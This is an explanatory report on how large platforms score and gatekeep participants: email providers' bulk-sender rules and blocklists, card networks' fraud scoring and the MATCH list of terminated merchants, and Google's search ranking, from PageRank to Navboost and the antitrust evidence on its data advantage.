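Yahoo's requirements are similar, but it declines to say how many messages make someone a bulk sender. Palisade, an email security vendor, checked Yahoo's pages in July 2026. Its guide, *Yahoo bulk sender requirements*, gives the same complaint limit of 0.3 percent and two days to honor an unsubscribe request.

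Microsoft followed on May 5, 2025. Its *Policies, Practices, and Guidelines* require SPF, DKIM and DMARC from any domain that sends more than 5,000 messages a day to Outlook.com, its consumer mail service. The rule covers only authentication, not complaint rates. According to the page, mail that fails goes first to the junk folder and may later be rejected. However, *Microsoft brings strict rules for bulk sending of Outlook emails*, in Windows Report, describes Microsoft's decision to reject such mail outright, partly because neither side could tell why a message had ended up in junk. Apple published guidelines for bulk senders in February 2025, according to the email company EmailLabs.

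The thresholds have hardly changed since. *Bulk Sender Rules in Late 2026* (Satish M, 2026) describes the change as stricter penalties rather than new rules. Gmail began rejecting some noncompliant mail in April 2024 and increased enforcement in November 2025, with both temporary and permanent rejections.

The published rules help senders see what to fix. A refused message comes back with a code for the requirement it failed, and Google's compliance dashboard shows the sender's status on each requirement. But meeting them all doesn't guarantee that mail reaches the inbox, because the private score still applies.

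### How a blocked sender asks for removal

A blocked sender first has to find out who is blocking its mail. The rejection message usually names either a shared blocklist or the mailbox provider's own system. With a shared list, the sender can look up its address, fix the cause and ask the list's operator to remove the address. Spamhaus takes removal requests for its main list of spam sources only from the network provider, so a small business may have to persuade its hosting company to make the request.

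A sender can't look itself up on a provider's private list and has to request mitigation through a form. Google says "only bulk senders" who meet all its requirements are eligible. A sender with too many complaints must first keep its complaint rate below 0.3 percent for seven days in a row. Read literally, Google's wording excludes anyone too small to count as a bulk sender, though it may be meant to exclude only bulk senders who break the rules.

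Yahoo's Sender Support Request form is also open to new senders. Yahoo may adjust a sender's reputation after a review but does not guarantee that mail will reach the inbox. Microsoft offers support to senders who follow its policies and warns that it may be unable to help others. It has also posted a notice that a fault might cause it to refuse mail from some IP addresses at higher rates, and asked affected senders to keep filing tickets.

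Some small operators find these procedures frustrating. Sean Kamath, who runs mail servers for family members, commented under Berezin's article that Google usually marks his mail as spam and that Microsoft's Hotmail claims he is on a blocklist. Berezin replied that this is almost always Microsoft's internal list. He said that Microsoft keeps moving its form and sometimes doesn't answer or sends a canned reply, but that it does remove small senders when the process works.

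American political campaigns have had a clearer arrangement since September 8, 2026, when Google opened its Verified Sender Program to political committees registered with federal, state, local or tribal election authorities. Cocito (2026) explains the terms in *Gmail Verified Sender Program*, written for NGP VAN, which sells software to progressive campaigns. A committee must prove its identity through an outside service, which costs about $100 per two-year election cycle, and keep its complaint rate under 0.3 percent. The rate is averaged over 14 days, so a good day can offset a bad one. Google can suspend a domain for seven days or remove it, but automatically readmits it once the committee has fixed its technical or complaint problems.

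People disagree about what members get in return. Campaigns & Elections describes the program as an exemption in *Google to Let Political Campaigns Bypass Gmail's Spam Filters*. Cocito says it is neither an allowlist nor a way around the filters. But he also writes that a removed committee's mail becomes "subject to Gmail's standard filtering", which suggests that members' mail is treated differently. Kenneth Pennington, a Democratic strategist, told The Philadelphia Inquirer (2026) that Google had created a "VIP lane". Google's spokesperson replied that members must meet strict requirements and that users stay in control of their inboxes. Spam Resource (2026), a blog about email delivery, reserves judgment until the program has run for a while, perhaps a whole election cycle.

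The program followed years of Republican complaints that Gmail unfairly filtered their fundraising mail. Google denied this, and the Federal Election Commission dismissed one such complaint. Whatever its effect on filtering, the program gave organized senders with political influence defined terms and automatic readmission, while Kamath has only a form to fill out.

### Where mailboxes have moved

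A domain's owner publishes an MX (mail exchanger) record in DNS, which tells other servers where to deliver the domain's mail. Researchers can use these public records to identify who receives mail for millions of domains.

By Berezin's count, the share of domains with MX records that ran their own mail server fell from 44.6 percent in 2016 to 22.4 percent on July 18, 2026. Google now receives mail for 21.8 percent of these domains and Microsoft for 16.8 percent, 38.6 percent together. The next named provider, the security company Proofpoint, has 1.9 percent. Berezin uses daily DNS data for the most popular million domains, about 659,000 of which have MX records, and identifies providers by comparing the server names in those records with some 310 known patterns. The data come from OpenINTEL, a measurement project at the University of Twente and two Dutch partners.

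Part of the ten-year change in these figures may come from OpenINTEL switching its list of popular domains from Alexa's to Tranco's in 2022, since the two lists contain somewhat different domains. Tranco's list also leans toward American and European domains. Berezin works for Live Direct Marketing, an email marketing firm with a commercial interest in the subject, although he publishes his results in enough detail for others to check.

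The count of self-run servers has a more serious problem, because a company can name its mail server after itself while someone else runs it. Liu, Akiwate and colleagues (2021), in *Who's Got Your Mail?*, give the example of gsipartners.com, whose MX record pointed to a server under its own name that was Google's. The researchers also checked how each server identified itself on connection and which security certificate it presented. On samples of 200 domains they had classified by hand, their combined method was right at least 97 percent of the time. MX records alone were right for only 40 percent of randomly chosen .com domains whose MX record no other domain shared, partly because many web hosts give each customer a server name under the customer's own domain by default. MX records did much better on popular domains, which are the sort Berezin counts, but he too acknowledges that he can't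 tell some outsourced servers from self-run ones.

That probably explains part of the gap between the two studies. Liu and colleagues found that 11.7 percent of popular domains ran their own server in June 2017, about a quarter of Berezin's figure for the year before. By June 2021 the share had fallen to 7.9 percent. They followed the same 93,538 domains throughout, so a change of list can't explain the decline. Berezin's 44.6 percent is therefore probably too high as a measure of how many domains ran their own servers, but his finding that the share has fallen looks sound.

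Google and Microsoft have smaller shares when domains of every size are counted. In *State of Email DNS 2026*, Rob (2026) counted 30.3 million domains for DNSArchive, a company that collects DNS records. Google had 11.97 percent and Microsoft had 9.60 percent. GoDaddy, which resells Microsoft's service, had another 4.5 percent. Providers outside the top 20 together had about 53 percent.

| Count | Domains covered | Date | Google | Microsoft | Own server |
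|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Liu and colleagues | 93,538 popular domains | June 2021 | 28.5% | 10.8% | 7.9% |
| Berezin | About 659,000 popular domains | July 2026 | 21.8% | 16.8% | 22.4% |
| Rob | 30.3 million domains of all sizes | May 2026 | 12.0% | 9.6% | Not reported |

The rows differ in method and coverage, so they don't form a trend. For a trend among popular domains, a better comparison with Berezin is Ruohonen's *Measuring Basic Load-Balancing and Fail-Over Setups for Email Delivery* (2020), which found that about 24 percent had at least one MX record at Google or Microsoft. Berezin, who counts only each domain's main record, puts the growth since then at about two points a year.

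Rob thinks most of the domains in his long tail belong to small businesses whose mail came with their web hosting, not to independent operators. Similarly, Liu and colleagues found that only 1,836 of 580,537 randomly sampled .com domains, about 0.3 percent, ran their own mail server in 2021.

All of these studies count domains rather than people, so a family's domain counts the same as gmail.com with all its personal accounts. For a shop that emails its customers, Google's share of their inboxes may be far larger than any figure in the table.

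### Did filtering cause the move?

Filtering could lead a domain's owner to stop running their own mail server, either because other people's filters refuse the domain's outgoing mail or because more spam comes in than the owner wants to handle.

The programmer Carlos Fenollosa gave up hosting his own mail after 20 years because of problems with outgoing mail, according to *email [deprecated]* (2022), a forum discussion. He wanted providers to replace permanent blocks with penalties that expire, to stop blocking whole ranges of addresses and to give legitimate servers some recourse. Holzbauer and colleagues measured delivery between different kinds of operator and found that large centralized operators and smaller ones had trouble exchanging mail, according to the summary in SBA Research's *USENIX ATC 2022*. The obstacle is real, but neither source shows how many people moved their mailboxes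 because of it.

The concentration figures can't show whether delivery problems drove mailboxes to large providers, because they rely on MX records, which cover only incoming mail. *Heads in the Clouds* (2021), a study of universities that moved to cloud services, notes that MX records also don't reveal where an institution stores its mail. Someone whose outgoing mail keeps bouncing can hire a sending service such as Mailgun and leave the mailboxes where they are, so being refused by Gmail is a stronger reason to outsource sending than to outsource email entirely.

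The evidence about incoming spam is better. Liu and colleagues found steady growth between 2017 and 2021 in the use of Proofpoint, Mimecast and similar companies, which filter a customer's incoming mail and forward the rest to the customer's own servers. These customers were paying for filtering and little else. The filtering companies also benefit from the scale of their data. Filtering probably did concentrate this part of the email business, although it favored specialist firms as well as Google and Microsoft.

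Other findings point to causes unrelated to filtering. Among American government domains, Google lost ground between late 2019 and 2021, and a quick check by Liu and colleagues suggested that most of those leaving went to Microsoft. Delivery problems are unlikely to explain a switch between two such large providers, but office software, price or purchasing habits could. Web hosting companies such as GoDaddy also lost mail customers, who weren't escaping the work of running a server because they had never run one. Some may have wanted a better sender reputation than their host's shared servers had, and many may have wanted the documents, calendars and storage that Google and Microsoft sell with email.

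Regional differences further weaken the filtering explanation. People everywhere need to reach Gmail users, yet Rob finds three German hosting companies among the world's ten largest mail providers, and Liu and colleagues found that local companies led in Russia and China. Reputation may push people to use a professional operator, but they don't have to choose Google or Microsoft. Liu and colleagues found that more than a quarter of the popular domains that stopped running their own mail server between 2017 and 2021 moved to one of those two companies. The rest moved elsewhere or no longer had a mail server that responded.

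Storage was an obvious attraction for personal accounts. When Gmail opened in 2004, it offered a free gigabyte, about 500 times what Hotmail then gave its users. Self-hosting had been falling for years before the 2024 rules, so they did not start that decline.

Nobody appears to have surveyed a large sample of administrators about why they moved, so any estimate of how much filtering, cost, storage and office software each contributed is a guess. Reputation scoring most likely discourages people from starting or keeping their own servers, while price and bundled software have more influence on which provider they choose. If so, email is a weak precedent for the claim that scoring creates dominant companies.

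DMARC adoption is a stronger precedent for the claim that the largest mailbox providers can set the terms. Berezin's data show a step up in adoption when Google and Yahoo, which receive much of the world's mail, began to require DMARC from bulk senders. The standard had been public for about a decade, but thousands of domain owners added a record only when the two companies required it.

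## How card networks score fraud and list risky merchants

When a shopper pays online by card, several companies check the payment before the shop learns whether it has gone through. The shop sends the card details to its payment processor, a company such as Stripe that connects shops to the card system. The processor scores the payment for fraud risk and may stop it there. Otherwise the request goes to the acquiring bank, or acquirer, which holds the shop's card account and answers to the card networks for the shop's conduct. One company often acts as both processor and acquirer. The acquirer sends the request across a network such as Visa or Mastercard, which can add its own risk score before forwarding it to the issuing bank, which gave the shopper the card. The issuing bank scores the payment again and approves or declines it.

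If the cardholder reports that someone else made the payment, the issuing bank can reverse it, which is called a chargeback. The cardholder rarely loses anything, because American law limits liability for a stolen credit card to $50 and the networks usually waive even that. Which company pays depends on how the thief used the card.

| How the thief paid | Who usually bears the loss |
|---|---|
| Stolen card number, online, with no extra check | The shop |
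| Online, after a successful 3D Secure check | The issuing bank |
| Counterfeit card, in a shop with a chip reader | The issuing bank |
| Counterfeit of a chip card, in a shop without a chip reader | The shop, through its acquirer |
| Any case where the shop owes the money but has gone out of business | The acquirer |

The networks can change how shops behave by rewriting these rules. Until October 2015, American issuing banks generally covered losses from counterfeit cards used in stores. The networks then moved those losses to shops without chip readers, which gave the shops a strong reason to buy the readers.

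### From printed lists to neural networks

In the 1970s, shop assistants checked card numbers against printed bulletins of stolen and canceled cards. These paper blocklists missed any stolen card whose owner had not yet noticed the theft. Banks later added automatic rules, such as declining a third electronics purchase within an hour. Thieves could learn these rules, which also sometimes blocked purchases by honest customers.

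HNC Software began selling banks a neural-network system called Falcon in 1992, and Visa started using neural networks the following year. A bank trains such a network on past payments known to be fraudulent or genuine. The network then scores each new payment using the amount, the type of shop, the time since the last purchase and how far these depart from the cardholder's habits. A $900 jewelry purchase may therefore get a low fraud score on one card and a high one on another.

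Ghosh and Reilly tested a neural network on Mellon Bank's card accounts in 1994. They trained it on past transactions and then ran it on all account activity over a later two-month period. It caught about ten times as many fraudulent accounts as the bank's existing rules, with a twentieth of the false positives. Much of that gain probably reflects how crude the rules were.

Later systems added data from outside a single bank. An issuing bank sees everything its own customers buy but knows little about a shop they have never used. A processor sees all of a shop's payments, along with details such as the shopper's device, but it can't see what a card is used for at shops that use another processor. A network sees payments between thousands of banks and millions of shops, though usually not the items bought.

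Suppose thieves copy 5,000 card numbers at one restaurant, from cards issued by 200 banks. Each bank has about 25 stolen cards and may not notice a connection. The card network can see that the cards with recent fraud were all used at that restaurant, and it can warn the banks about the rest before thieves use them. The industry calls the restaurant a common point of purchase.

Pooling helps processors too. Stripe says that about 90% of cards new to a given shop have already appeared elsewhere on its network. A company can also pool data without running a card network. FICO, which bought HNC in 2002, trains Falcon on records that thousands of banks contribute. Companies that score fraud rarely publish how much accuracy they would lose with half the data, so outsiders can't tell how large an advantage more data gives or where that advantage levels off.

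### Where a shop should draw the line

A score becomes useful only when someone decides how much risk to accept. Let *p* be the probability that a payment is fraudulent, *m* the shop's profit if it is genuine and *L* the shop's loss if it is not. On average, accepting the payment is worth (1 − *p*)*m* − *pL*, and refusing it is worth nothing. The shop should therefore refuse when

*p* > *m* / (*m* + *L*).

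If the shop buys an item for 100 dollars and sells it for 110, *m* is 10. If the payment is fraudulent, the chargeback reverses the 110 dollars and the shop loses the goods it bought for 100, so *L* is 100. The cutoff is 10/110, or 9.1 percent. Of eleven payments at that cutoff, ten are genuine and earn the shop 100 dollars in total, and the fraudulent one loses it 100. The shop therefore makes the same amount whether it accepts or refuses all eleven, but refusing them turns away ten honest customers.

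Thinner margins lower the cutoff. If the shop makes only 2 dollars on the same item, it should refuse any payment with more than a 2 percent chance of fraud. A studio that sells a 60-dollar game as a download can accept much more risk. Another copy costs it almost nothing, so a fraudulent sale might cost it only a 15-dollar dispute fee, and the cutoff is 60/75, or 80 percent. To maximize its own profit, the studio should accept even payments that are more likely than not to be fraudulent, as long as the chance of fraud is below 80 percent.

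The rule is easy to misapply, because *m* should include the value of future purchases lost when a customer takes offense at a declined payment and never returns. If those are worth another 40 dollars to the first shop, *m* rises to 50 and the cutoff to 33 percent. A score from 0 to 99 also isn't a probability, so before applying the rule a shop has to check what share of its past payments at each score were fraudulent. Stripe's default threshold of 75 can't suit both the reseller and the game studio.

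Liability rules also change the cutoff. When a payment passes 3D Secure, the issuing bank takes on the risk. It may earn about 2 dollars in fees on a 110-dollar payment and lose the full 110 if the payment is fraudulent, so its cutoff is a 1.8 percent chance of fraud. A shop that uses 3D Secure to avoid chargebacks may therefore leave the decision to a bank that has more reason to refuse its customers.

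### Monitoring the merchants

The game studio's 80 percent cutoff would leave issuing banks to handle the disputes and replace the cards, and cardholders to notice the fraudulent charges. The networks therefore also score merchants, mainly by how many of their sales end in fraud reports or disputes.

Visa (2025) merged its older programs into the Visa Acquirer Monitoring Program, which took effect on June 1, 2025. Each month, Visa adds up a merchant's fraud reports and disputes on payments made without the physical card, then divides the total by the number of settled payments. In the United States, Canada, Europe and Asia-Pacific, Visa labels a merchant "excessive" if this ratio reaches 1.5 percent, a limit it lowered from 2.2 percent on April 1, 2026. The merchant must also have at least 1,500 fraud reports and disputes that month.

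The minimum count protects small shops. A shop with 100,000 such payments a month reaches both limits at 1,500 cases, but a shop with 20,000 would reach the minimum count only at a ratio of 7.5 percent. Gmail publishes no such minimum for its complaint limits.

One fraudulent payment can count twice, once when the issuing bank reports the fraud and again when it files a dispute. The processor Checkout.com explains in *Update to the Visa Acquirer Monitoring Program* that Visa raised its limits partly because the new formula includes fraud disputes. If every stolen-card purchase led to both a report and a dispute, the shop with 100,000 payments would reach the limit at 750 such purchases, or 0.75 percent of its payments.

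Acquirers have much lower limits than merchants. Visa treats an acquirer as "above standard" when the combined ratio for all its merchants reaches 0.5 percent, and as excessive at 0.7 percent. An acquirer with 2,000 cases on 500,000 payments has a ratio of 0.4 percent. If it takes on a shop with 1,400 cases on 100,000 payments, Visa would not flag the shop, but the acquirer's ratio would rise to 0.57 percent. Visa would then charge fees to the acquirer, which may pass them on to merchants, according to TabaPay's *The Next Phase of Visa's VAMP initiative*. The acquirer therefore has a reason to drop merchants that are within Visa's merchant limit.

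Merchants can also lower their ratio by settling complaints early. Visa doesn't count disputes toward the ratio if merchants resolve them through "pre-dispute" services, which typically refund the customer before the bank files a formal dispute. Verifi, which Visa bought in 2019, sells such a service, so Visa earns money from helping merchants stay under a limit that Visa sets.

Mastercard has a similar program for excessive chargebacks. TabaPay's *Network Monitoring Programs* lists the thresholds as at least 100 chargebacks and a ratio of 1.5 percent for the lower tier, and 300 chargebacks and 3 percent for the upper tier. In July 2026 Mastercard added a much faster program for suspected scam merchants. According to Chargebacks911's *Mastercard Chargebacks Knowledge Guide*, the acquirer has 72 hours to investigate a flagged merchant and must close its account immediately if it confirms a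 scam. Paysight's *Mastercard Scam Merchant Monitoring Program 2026* adds that merchants with less than six months of Mastercard history face stricter limits on chargebacks and refunds, which fits Friedman and Resnick's model. Chargebacks911 and Paysight both sell services to merchants worried about these rules.

### MATCH, the list of terminated merchants

When an acquirer closes a merchant's account for certain reasons, it must add the merchant to a Mastercard database called MATCH (Mastercard Alert To Control High-risk Merchants). Every other acquirer must search the database before signing up a new merchant. Mastercard's *Security Rules and Procedures* (2025) gives eleven grounds for a listing, including stolen card data, excessive fraud or chargebacks, illegal sales and breaches of Mastercard's standards. Some grounds involve no dishonesty by the merchant, such as being insolvent or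 likely to become so, or having an account opened by a thief who used the owner's identity.

The acquirer reports the business's name, address, phone number, tax number and website to MATCH, along with similar information about its owners. A later search can match on any of several details, such as an owner's phone number or social security number. It also finds names that sound alike or contain a likely typing error, so "Easy" matches "EZ". A spammer can buy a new domain for a few dollars, but a shop owner who founds a new company keeps the same social security number. MATCH therefore largely prevents owners from escaping a listing by starting a new company, but a mistaken listing follows them too.

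Very small businesses can be listed because of chargebacks. Mastercard's February 2025 manual set the threshold at chargebacks above 1.5 percent of sales and totaling at least $5,000 over three months. Stripe's *Terminated merchant files* gives a stricter threshold of 1 percent and $5,000 within a single month. In Stripe's example, a business with 125 Mastercard sales and six chargebacks totaling $6,250 has a ratio of 4.8 percent and qualifies for the list if its account is closed, even if it later wins the disputes. The Visa Merchant Screening Service requires 1,000 disputes and a ratio of 1.8 percent.

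Mastercard keeps a merchant on its MATCH list for five years. It removes the merchant early only if the acquirer reports adding it by mistake, or if the merchant was listed for failing the card industry's data security standard and has since met it. A merchant that pays off its chargebacks and runs a clean business for two years stays on the list. A Visa listing also lasts five years, and the bank that made it can change or delete it only if the original entry was wrong.

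A merchant that disputes a listing has to persuade the acquirer that dropped it as a customer. Mastercard requires the acquirer to answer questions about a listing within seven days and removal requests within 30, to disclose the reason code, and to accept requests from merchants without a lawyer. It also forbids acquirers to threaten a listing to collect minor debts. But an acquirer that fails to list a merchant can face a penalty from Mastercard and a claim from the next acquirer to take the merchant on, so listing is the safer choice when the acquirer is in doubt.

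The Green Sheet, a trade magazine for the payments business, describes a well-known merchant whose acquirer listed it for "fraud" during a public controversy, although there had been no fraud. The acquirer eventually withdrew the listing and acknowledged that its reasons had been purely reputational. One anecdote can't show how common such listings are, but it shows that the reason code can be false and that the correction depended on the acquirer that had made the error.

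MATCH only provides information, and Mastercard states that an acquirer may accept a listed merchant. But according to Stripe, most processors reject listed businesses automatically, and Stripe generally does too. Since October 15, 2026, according to Mastercard's *MATCH Pro*, a search also returns a risk score and several fraud signals for the merchant. Acquirers can therefore receive a score even for applicants that no bank has ever dropped.

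### Steam and itch.io

Payment companies can also cut off sales that are neither fraudulent nor disputed. In 2025 Collective Shout, an Australian group that campaigns against the sexualization of women and girls, objected to *No Mercy*, a game that had briefly been sold on the independent game marketplace itch.io. According to Checkpoint Gaming's *Itch.io delists all “adult” games to keep its payment processors happy* (2025), the group wrote to the major payment companies and demanded that they stop serving sites that hosted games about rape, incest and child sexual abuse.

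Steam, the largest store for PC games, banned "certain kinds of adult content" on July 15 and removed some games. 404 Media's *Steam Bends to Payment Processors on Porn Games* reports that Steam blamed restrictions from payment processors and financial institutions. On July 23 itch.io hid every game marked as adult from its search and browsing pages. It restored the free ones about a week later, but suspended Stripe payments for adult content and looked for other processors.

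Mastercard and Valve, which owns Steam, give different accounts of why NSFW games were taken down. In *Clarifying recent headlines on gaming content* (2025), Mastercard denied having evaluated any game or required any restriction, and said it allows all lawful purchases. Valve told PC Gamer that Mastercard had ignored its request to talk directly and had dealt with the processors and their acquiring banks instead. In PC Gamer's *Mastercard deflects blame for NSFW games being taken down*, Valve says the processors then rejected its policy of selling any legal game and cited Mastercard's Rule 5.12.7. That rule bans illegal transactions and any that, in Mastercard's sole discretion, "may damage the goodwill of the Corporation or reflect negatively on the Marks".

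Both accounts may be true. Mastercard can fine an acquirer that ignores a complaint under the rule, so an acquirer or processor has a reason to refuse doubtful content without waiting for Mastercard to judge a particular game. If that is what happened, no company made the decision alone, and Valve had nobody to appeal to. Outsiders can't tell how specific the pressure was without seeing the messages between Mastercard and the processors.

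The payment companies also had legal reasons for caution. Law360's *Visa Can't Escape Claims It Helped Monetize Child Porn* reports a July 2026 federal ruling that Visa must face claims that it knew about and profited from child sexual abuse material on Pornhub. Mastercard requires sites that publish users' adult content to verify uploaders' age and identity and review everything before publication. Itch.io has over two million product pages, and anyone can publish there with few checks.

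Steam approves every product page, so it could pick out individual games. Itch.io could not trust its sellers' own labels, so it hid all adult content. In *Update on NSFW content* (2025), itch.io says that as a small company it has "limited ability to 'push back.'" Losing PayPal would have stopped it from paying many of its sellers, including those who had never made an adult game.

### Did scoring make the networks large?

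Card payments are concentrated in a few networks. In 2022 Visa handled 39 percent of purchases on the world's main card networks, China's UnionPay 34 percent and Mastercard 24 percent, according to the Nilson Report. The US Justice Department alleges that Visa carries more than 60 percent of American debit card transactions and collects over 7 billion dollars a year in fees on them, while Mastercard carries less than a quarter.

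Visa and Mastercard probably did not gain their power through fraud scoring, because both were national networks long before Falcon and Visa's first neural network. Bank of America launched the card that became Visa in 1958 and began licensing it to other banks in 1966, the year a rival group of banks founded what became Mastercard. Shops accepted the cards because many shoppers carried them, and shoppers carried them because many shops accepted them. This network effect was already working when fraud control consisted of printed bulletins.

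The government's case against Visa also relies on other causes. The U.S. Department of Justice's *U.S. v. Visa, Inc* classifies the suit, filed in September 2024, as a monopolization case. Stephen Aschettino, a lawyer at Fox Rothschild, told Payments Dive in August 2026 that the government argues that network effects and exclusive deals kept competitors out. He expected Visa to defend its practices as innovation and security, so fraud prevention may come up mainly as Visa's justification. Visa denies having a monopoly and says it had legitimate business reasons for its conduct.

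Judge John Koeltl's *Memorandum Opinion and Order* (2025) allowed the suit to proceed. In October 2025 he let cardholders and merchants continue similar suits to seek a change in Visa's conduct, but not damages, according to Bloomberg Law's *Visa Escapes Federal Damages Claims From Cardholders, Merchants* (2025). At the end of August 2026, Payments Dive reported that a magistrate judge had extended the deadline for gathering evidence to January 29, 2027. The court had set no trial date, and a trial looked likely in 2028 unless the parties settled. A separate dispute over credit card fees is closer to ending. In June 2026 a federal judge gave preliminary approval to a $38 billion settlement between merchants and the two networks, according to BNN Bloomberg's *Visa, Mastercard US$38 billion swipe fee settlement wins U.S. judge’s approval* (2026).

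Scoring could still protect the networks from newcomers. A new network would have no fraud history to learn from, so it would either lose more to thieves or refuse more honest customers. Brazil's experience suggests that this barrier is not decisive. The central bank launched Pix, an instant payment system, in November 2020 and required the larger banks to join. By 2022 Brazilians made more payments with Pix than with either credit or debit cards. Pix isn't a perfect comparison, because the payer sends money from a bank account and a thief can't simply reuse a card number. Still, the central bank could compel banks to take part, and it overcame the network effect without decades of card data.

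Scoring has clearly added to card networks' power over merchants. A MATCH listing is so damaging because of Mastercard's size, since few online shops can survive without cards, but banks need the list to learn which merchants other banks have dropped. American Express acquirers can also add merchants to it under American Express's rules, and Stripe notes that other networks can request a listing when a merchant breaches their limits. A shop that has a dispute with one bank over one network's rules can therefore lose access to every network.

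## How search ranking judges websites

A card network can judge a merchant by how its past sales turned out, but a search engine rarely has such a record, because visitors who find a page useless leave without filing a dispute. In the late 1990s Larry Page and Sergey Brin, two students at Stanford University, used the links between pages as a substitute. They reasoned that people who link to a page are usually vouching for it, and in 1998 they founded Google on a ranking that counted links.

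Google handles about 90 percent of the world's web searches, according to 2024 data cited in *Sources of Market Power in Web Search* (Allcott, Castillo and colleagues, 2026). A website that Google ranks low has few other ways to reach people who search.

### PageRank

PageRank treats each link as a vote and gives more weight to votes from pages that have many votes themselves. In its usual form, the score of a page *p* is

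PR(*p*) = (1 − *d*)/*N* + *d* × Σ PR(*q*)/L(*q*)

The sum covers every page *q* that links to *p*. L(*q*) is the number of links on *q*, *N* is the number of pages, and *d* is a "damping factor", usually 0.85. The formula describes someone who follows a random link on the current page 85 percent of the time and otherwise jumps to a random page. A page's PageRank is the share of time this person spends on it.

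Suppose the web has three pages. A links to B and C, B links to C, and C links to A. The scores must satisfy:

- A = 0.05 + 0.85 × C
- B = 0.05 + 0.85 × A/2
- C = 0.05 + 0.85 × (A/2 + B)

Each score depends on the others, so a computer starts with 1/3 for each page and applies the equations repeatedly until the numbers stop changing. The first round gives A 0.333, B 0.192 and C 0.475, and the scores settle at about 0.388, 0.215 and 0.397. A and B have one incoming link each, but A scores much higher because C, the top page, links only to A, while B gets only half of A's vote.

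Page and Brin published the PageRank method, and links are public, so anyone with a large enough copy of the web could have checked the scores. Outsiders can't check a Gmail rating or a Stripe fraud score.

### Why Google moved to private signals

Spammers could also tell from the formula that fake links would raise a page's score. Suppose B pays C for a link, so that C links to both A and B. B's score rises from 0.215 to 0.333 and A's falls from 0.388 to 0.234, although neither page has changed. C's score rises too, because B links to C and passes on part of its higher score.

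Spammers can also create the pages that link to their site, at almost no cost. A page with no incoming links still gets the minimum score, (1 − *d*)/*N*, and can pass most of it on. If a spammer makes 1,000 such pages that link only to one target, the target scores about 850 times the minimum. This is a Sybil attack.

Brokers sold links openly in the 2000s. Google's browser toolbar helped them set prices because it showed a rounded PageRank for any page, a feature Google removed in 2016. In 2011 The New York Times asked Google about thousands of paid links to the retailer J. C. Penney. Google demoted the store by hand, and within two hours it fell from first place to 68th in searches for "living room furniture".

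Google bans buying and selling links to influence ranking. Because it can't check the whole web by hand, it enforces the ban mostly with automated systems, which it revises in "spam updates". The best-known of these systems, Penguin, demoted sites with suspicious links when Google introduced it in 2012. Since 2016 Penguin has mostly discounted such links instead of demoting the site, which makes it harder to sabotage a competitor by pointing bad links at its site.

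Content farms published masses of cheap articles written to match popular searches, so their pages could look relevant without being any good. Google engineer HJ Kim described a quality score called Q*, which depends mostly on the site rather than on the search, in an interview that the U.S. Department of Justice used as an exhibit in its antitrust case against Google. Search Engine Land's *The ABCs of Google ranking signals* reports that Kim called page quality "incredibly important".

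Kim said that PageRank is now a single signal that measures a page's distance from a known good source and feeds into the quality score. That blocks the 1,000-page trick, because pages that no good source links to, even indirectly, have no trust to pass on. But somebody, presumably Google, has to decide which sources are good. The system has moved from counting votes from every page to relying on a list of trusted sources, as Douceur's argument about Sybil attacks would predict.

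Links may matter less than many website owners assume. PPC Land's *Google court ruling reveals quality signals derived from webpage content* cites testimony from James Allan, one of Google's experts, that most of the quality signal comes from the page itself. Search Engine Roundtable, a search news site, cautions that statements in the court documents may not describe how Google works today.

Google keeps the details private for much the same reason as the email providers do. Kim warned that Q* would be easy to reverse-engineer because it hardly changes from one search to the next. According to Search Engine Roundtable's *Google Search Monopoly Appeal Legal Docs Mention Search Signals*, Google also objects to giving competitors the spam score it assigns to each page, partly because spammers could work out its methods.

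### Manual penalties and reconsideration requests

Google's staff can still penalize a site by hand, which Google calls a manual action. Google then notifies the owner through Search Console, its free service for website owners, and names the rule the site broke. The penalty may lower the ranking of some pages or the whole site, or remove the site from the results.

To get the penalty lifted, the owner has to fix the problem throughout the site and send a reconsideration request that explains what went wrong and documents the repairs. For paid links, this means having them taken down or asking Google to disregard any the owner can't remove. Google's reviewers usually take several days or weeks, and link cases can take longer. If they refuse, the owner can do more work and apply again. By contrast, a merchant on Mastercard's MATCH list may stay on it for five years even after cleaning up its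 business.

An automated demotion is much harder to contest than a manual action. The owner gets no notice, and a reconsideration request is useless because there is no penalty for a reviewer to lift. Google advises owners to improve the site and wait for its systems to detect the changes, which can take months. Small sites that lose their visitors after a ranking update are usually in this position. A manual action also does not settle whether the rule itself is fair, as in the European dispute over Google's "site reputation abuse" policy on content that websites publish for other companies.

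### What Google learns from clicks

Searchers' behavior is harder to buy than links, though it can be faked. The U.S. District Court for the District of Columbia's *Memorandum Opinion* (2024), in which Judge Amit Mehta ruled that Google illegally maintained a monopoly, describes how Google uses this behavior. Google records which results people click and how quickly they return to the results page. It also logs IP addresses, partly to catch fraudulent clicks.

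Google's Navboost ranking system records which pages people click after each search. If most people who search for a boiler's error code settle on the fourth result, Navboost can move that page up, regardless of its links. Google trains Navboost on 13 months of data, and Microsoft's search engine, Bing, would need more than 17 years to collect as much.

Google's lead is largest on unusual searches. Michael Whinston, an economist who testified for the government, examined 3.7 million different search phrases and found that 93 percent appeared only on Google and 4.8 percent only on Bing.

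Newer AI systems need less of this data. Google's older signals use up to a trillion examples, while some newer ones need about a billion. But the newer systems have not replaced Navboost. According to another exhibit from the U.S. Department of Justice, Google trained one of them, RankEmbed, on a sample from a single month of searches. It is fast and does well on common searches but can do poorly on rare ones.

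### How much more data helps

Google's expert, Edward Fox, tried to measure Google's data advantage by retraining its ranking signals on roughly as much data as Bing has. Human raters then compared the results for a sample of mobile searches. Fox concluded that the data advantage explained only 2.9 percent of the quality gap between Google and Bing.

Mehta gave the experiment little weight. He found it odd that Google had never followed it up outside the lawsuit, and that Google kept so much costly data if it needed so little. The second point is not decisive, since Google also uses the data to sell advertising. Mehta's better objection was that Fox retrained signals that Google's engineers had developed over many years with the full data. A company with only Bing's data might never have invented them.

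Klein, Kurmangaliyeva and colleagues (2025), in *How Important Are User-Generated Data for Search Result Quality?*, tested a much smaller search engine, Cliqz of Munich. In April 2020 Cliqz kept its algorithm fixed and answered 5,000 searches from German users with varying amounts of its data on past searches, from 0.1 percent to all of it. People who didn't know where the results came from rated a sample of them.

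For the most popular 5 percent of queries, Cliqz's results were about as good as Google's and stopped improving once it used about 20 percent of its data. The other 95 percent of queries made up 74 percent of all searches. For these, Cliqz's results were much worse than Google's and were still improving when it used all its data. The experiment can't show whether more data would have closed the gap. Cliqz announced soon afterwards that it was shutting down.

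Klein and colleagues also cite an experiment at a smaller Chinese search engine that drew on the market leader's search suggestions. When the smaller engine removed them, clicks on its suggestions fell by 4.6 percent.

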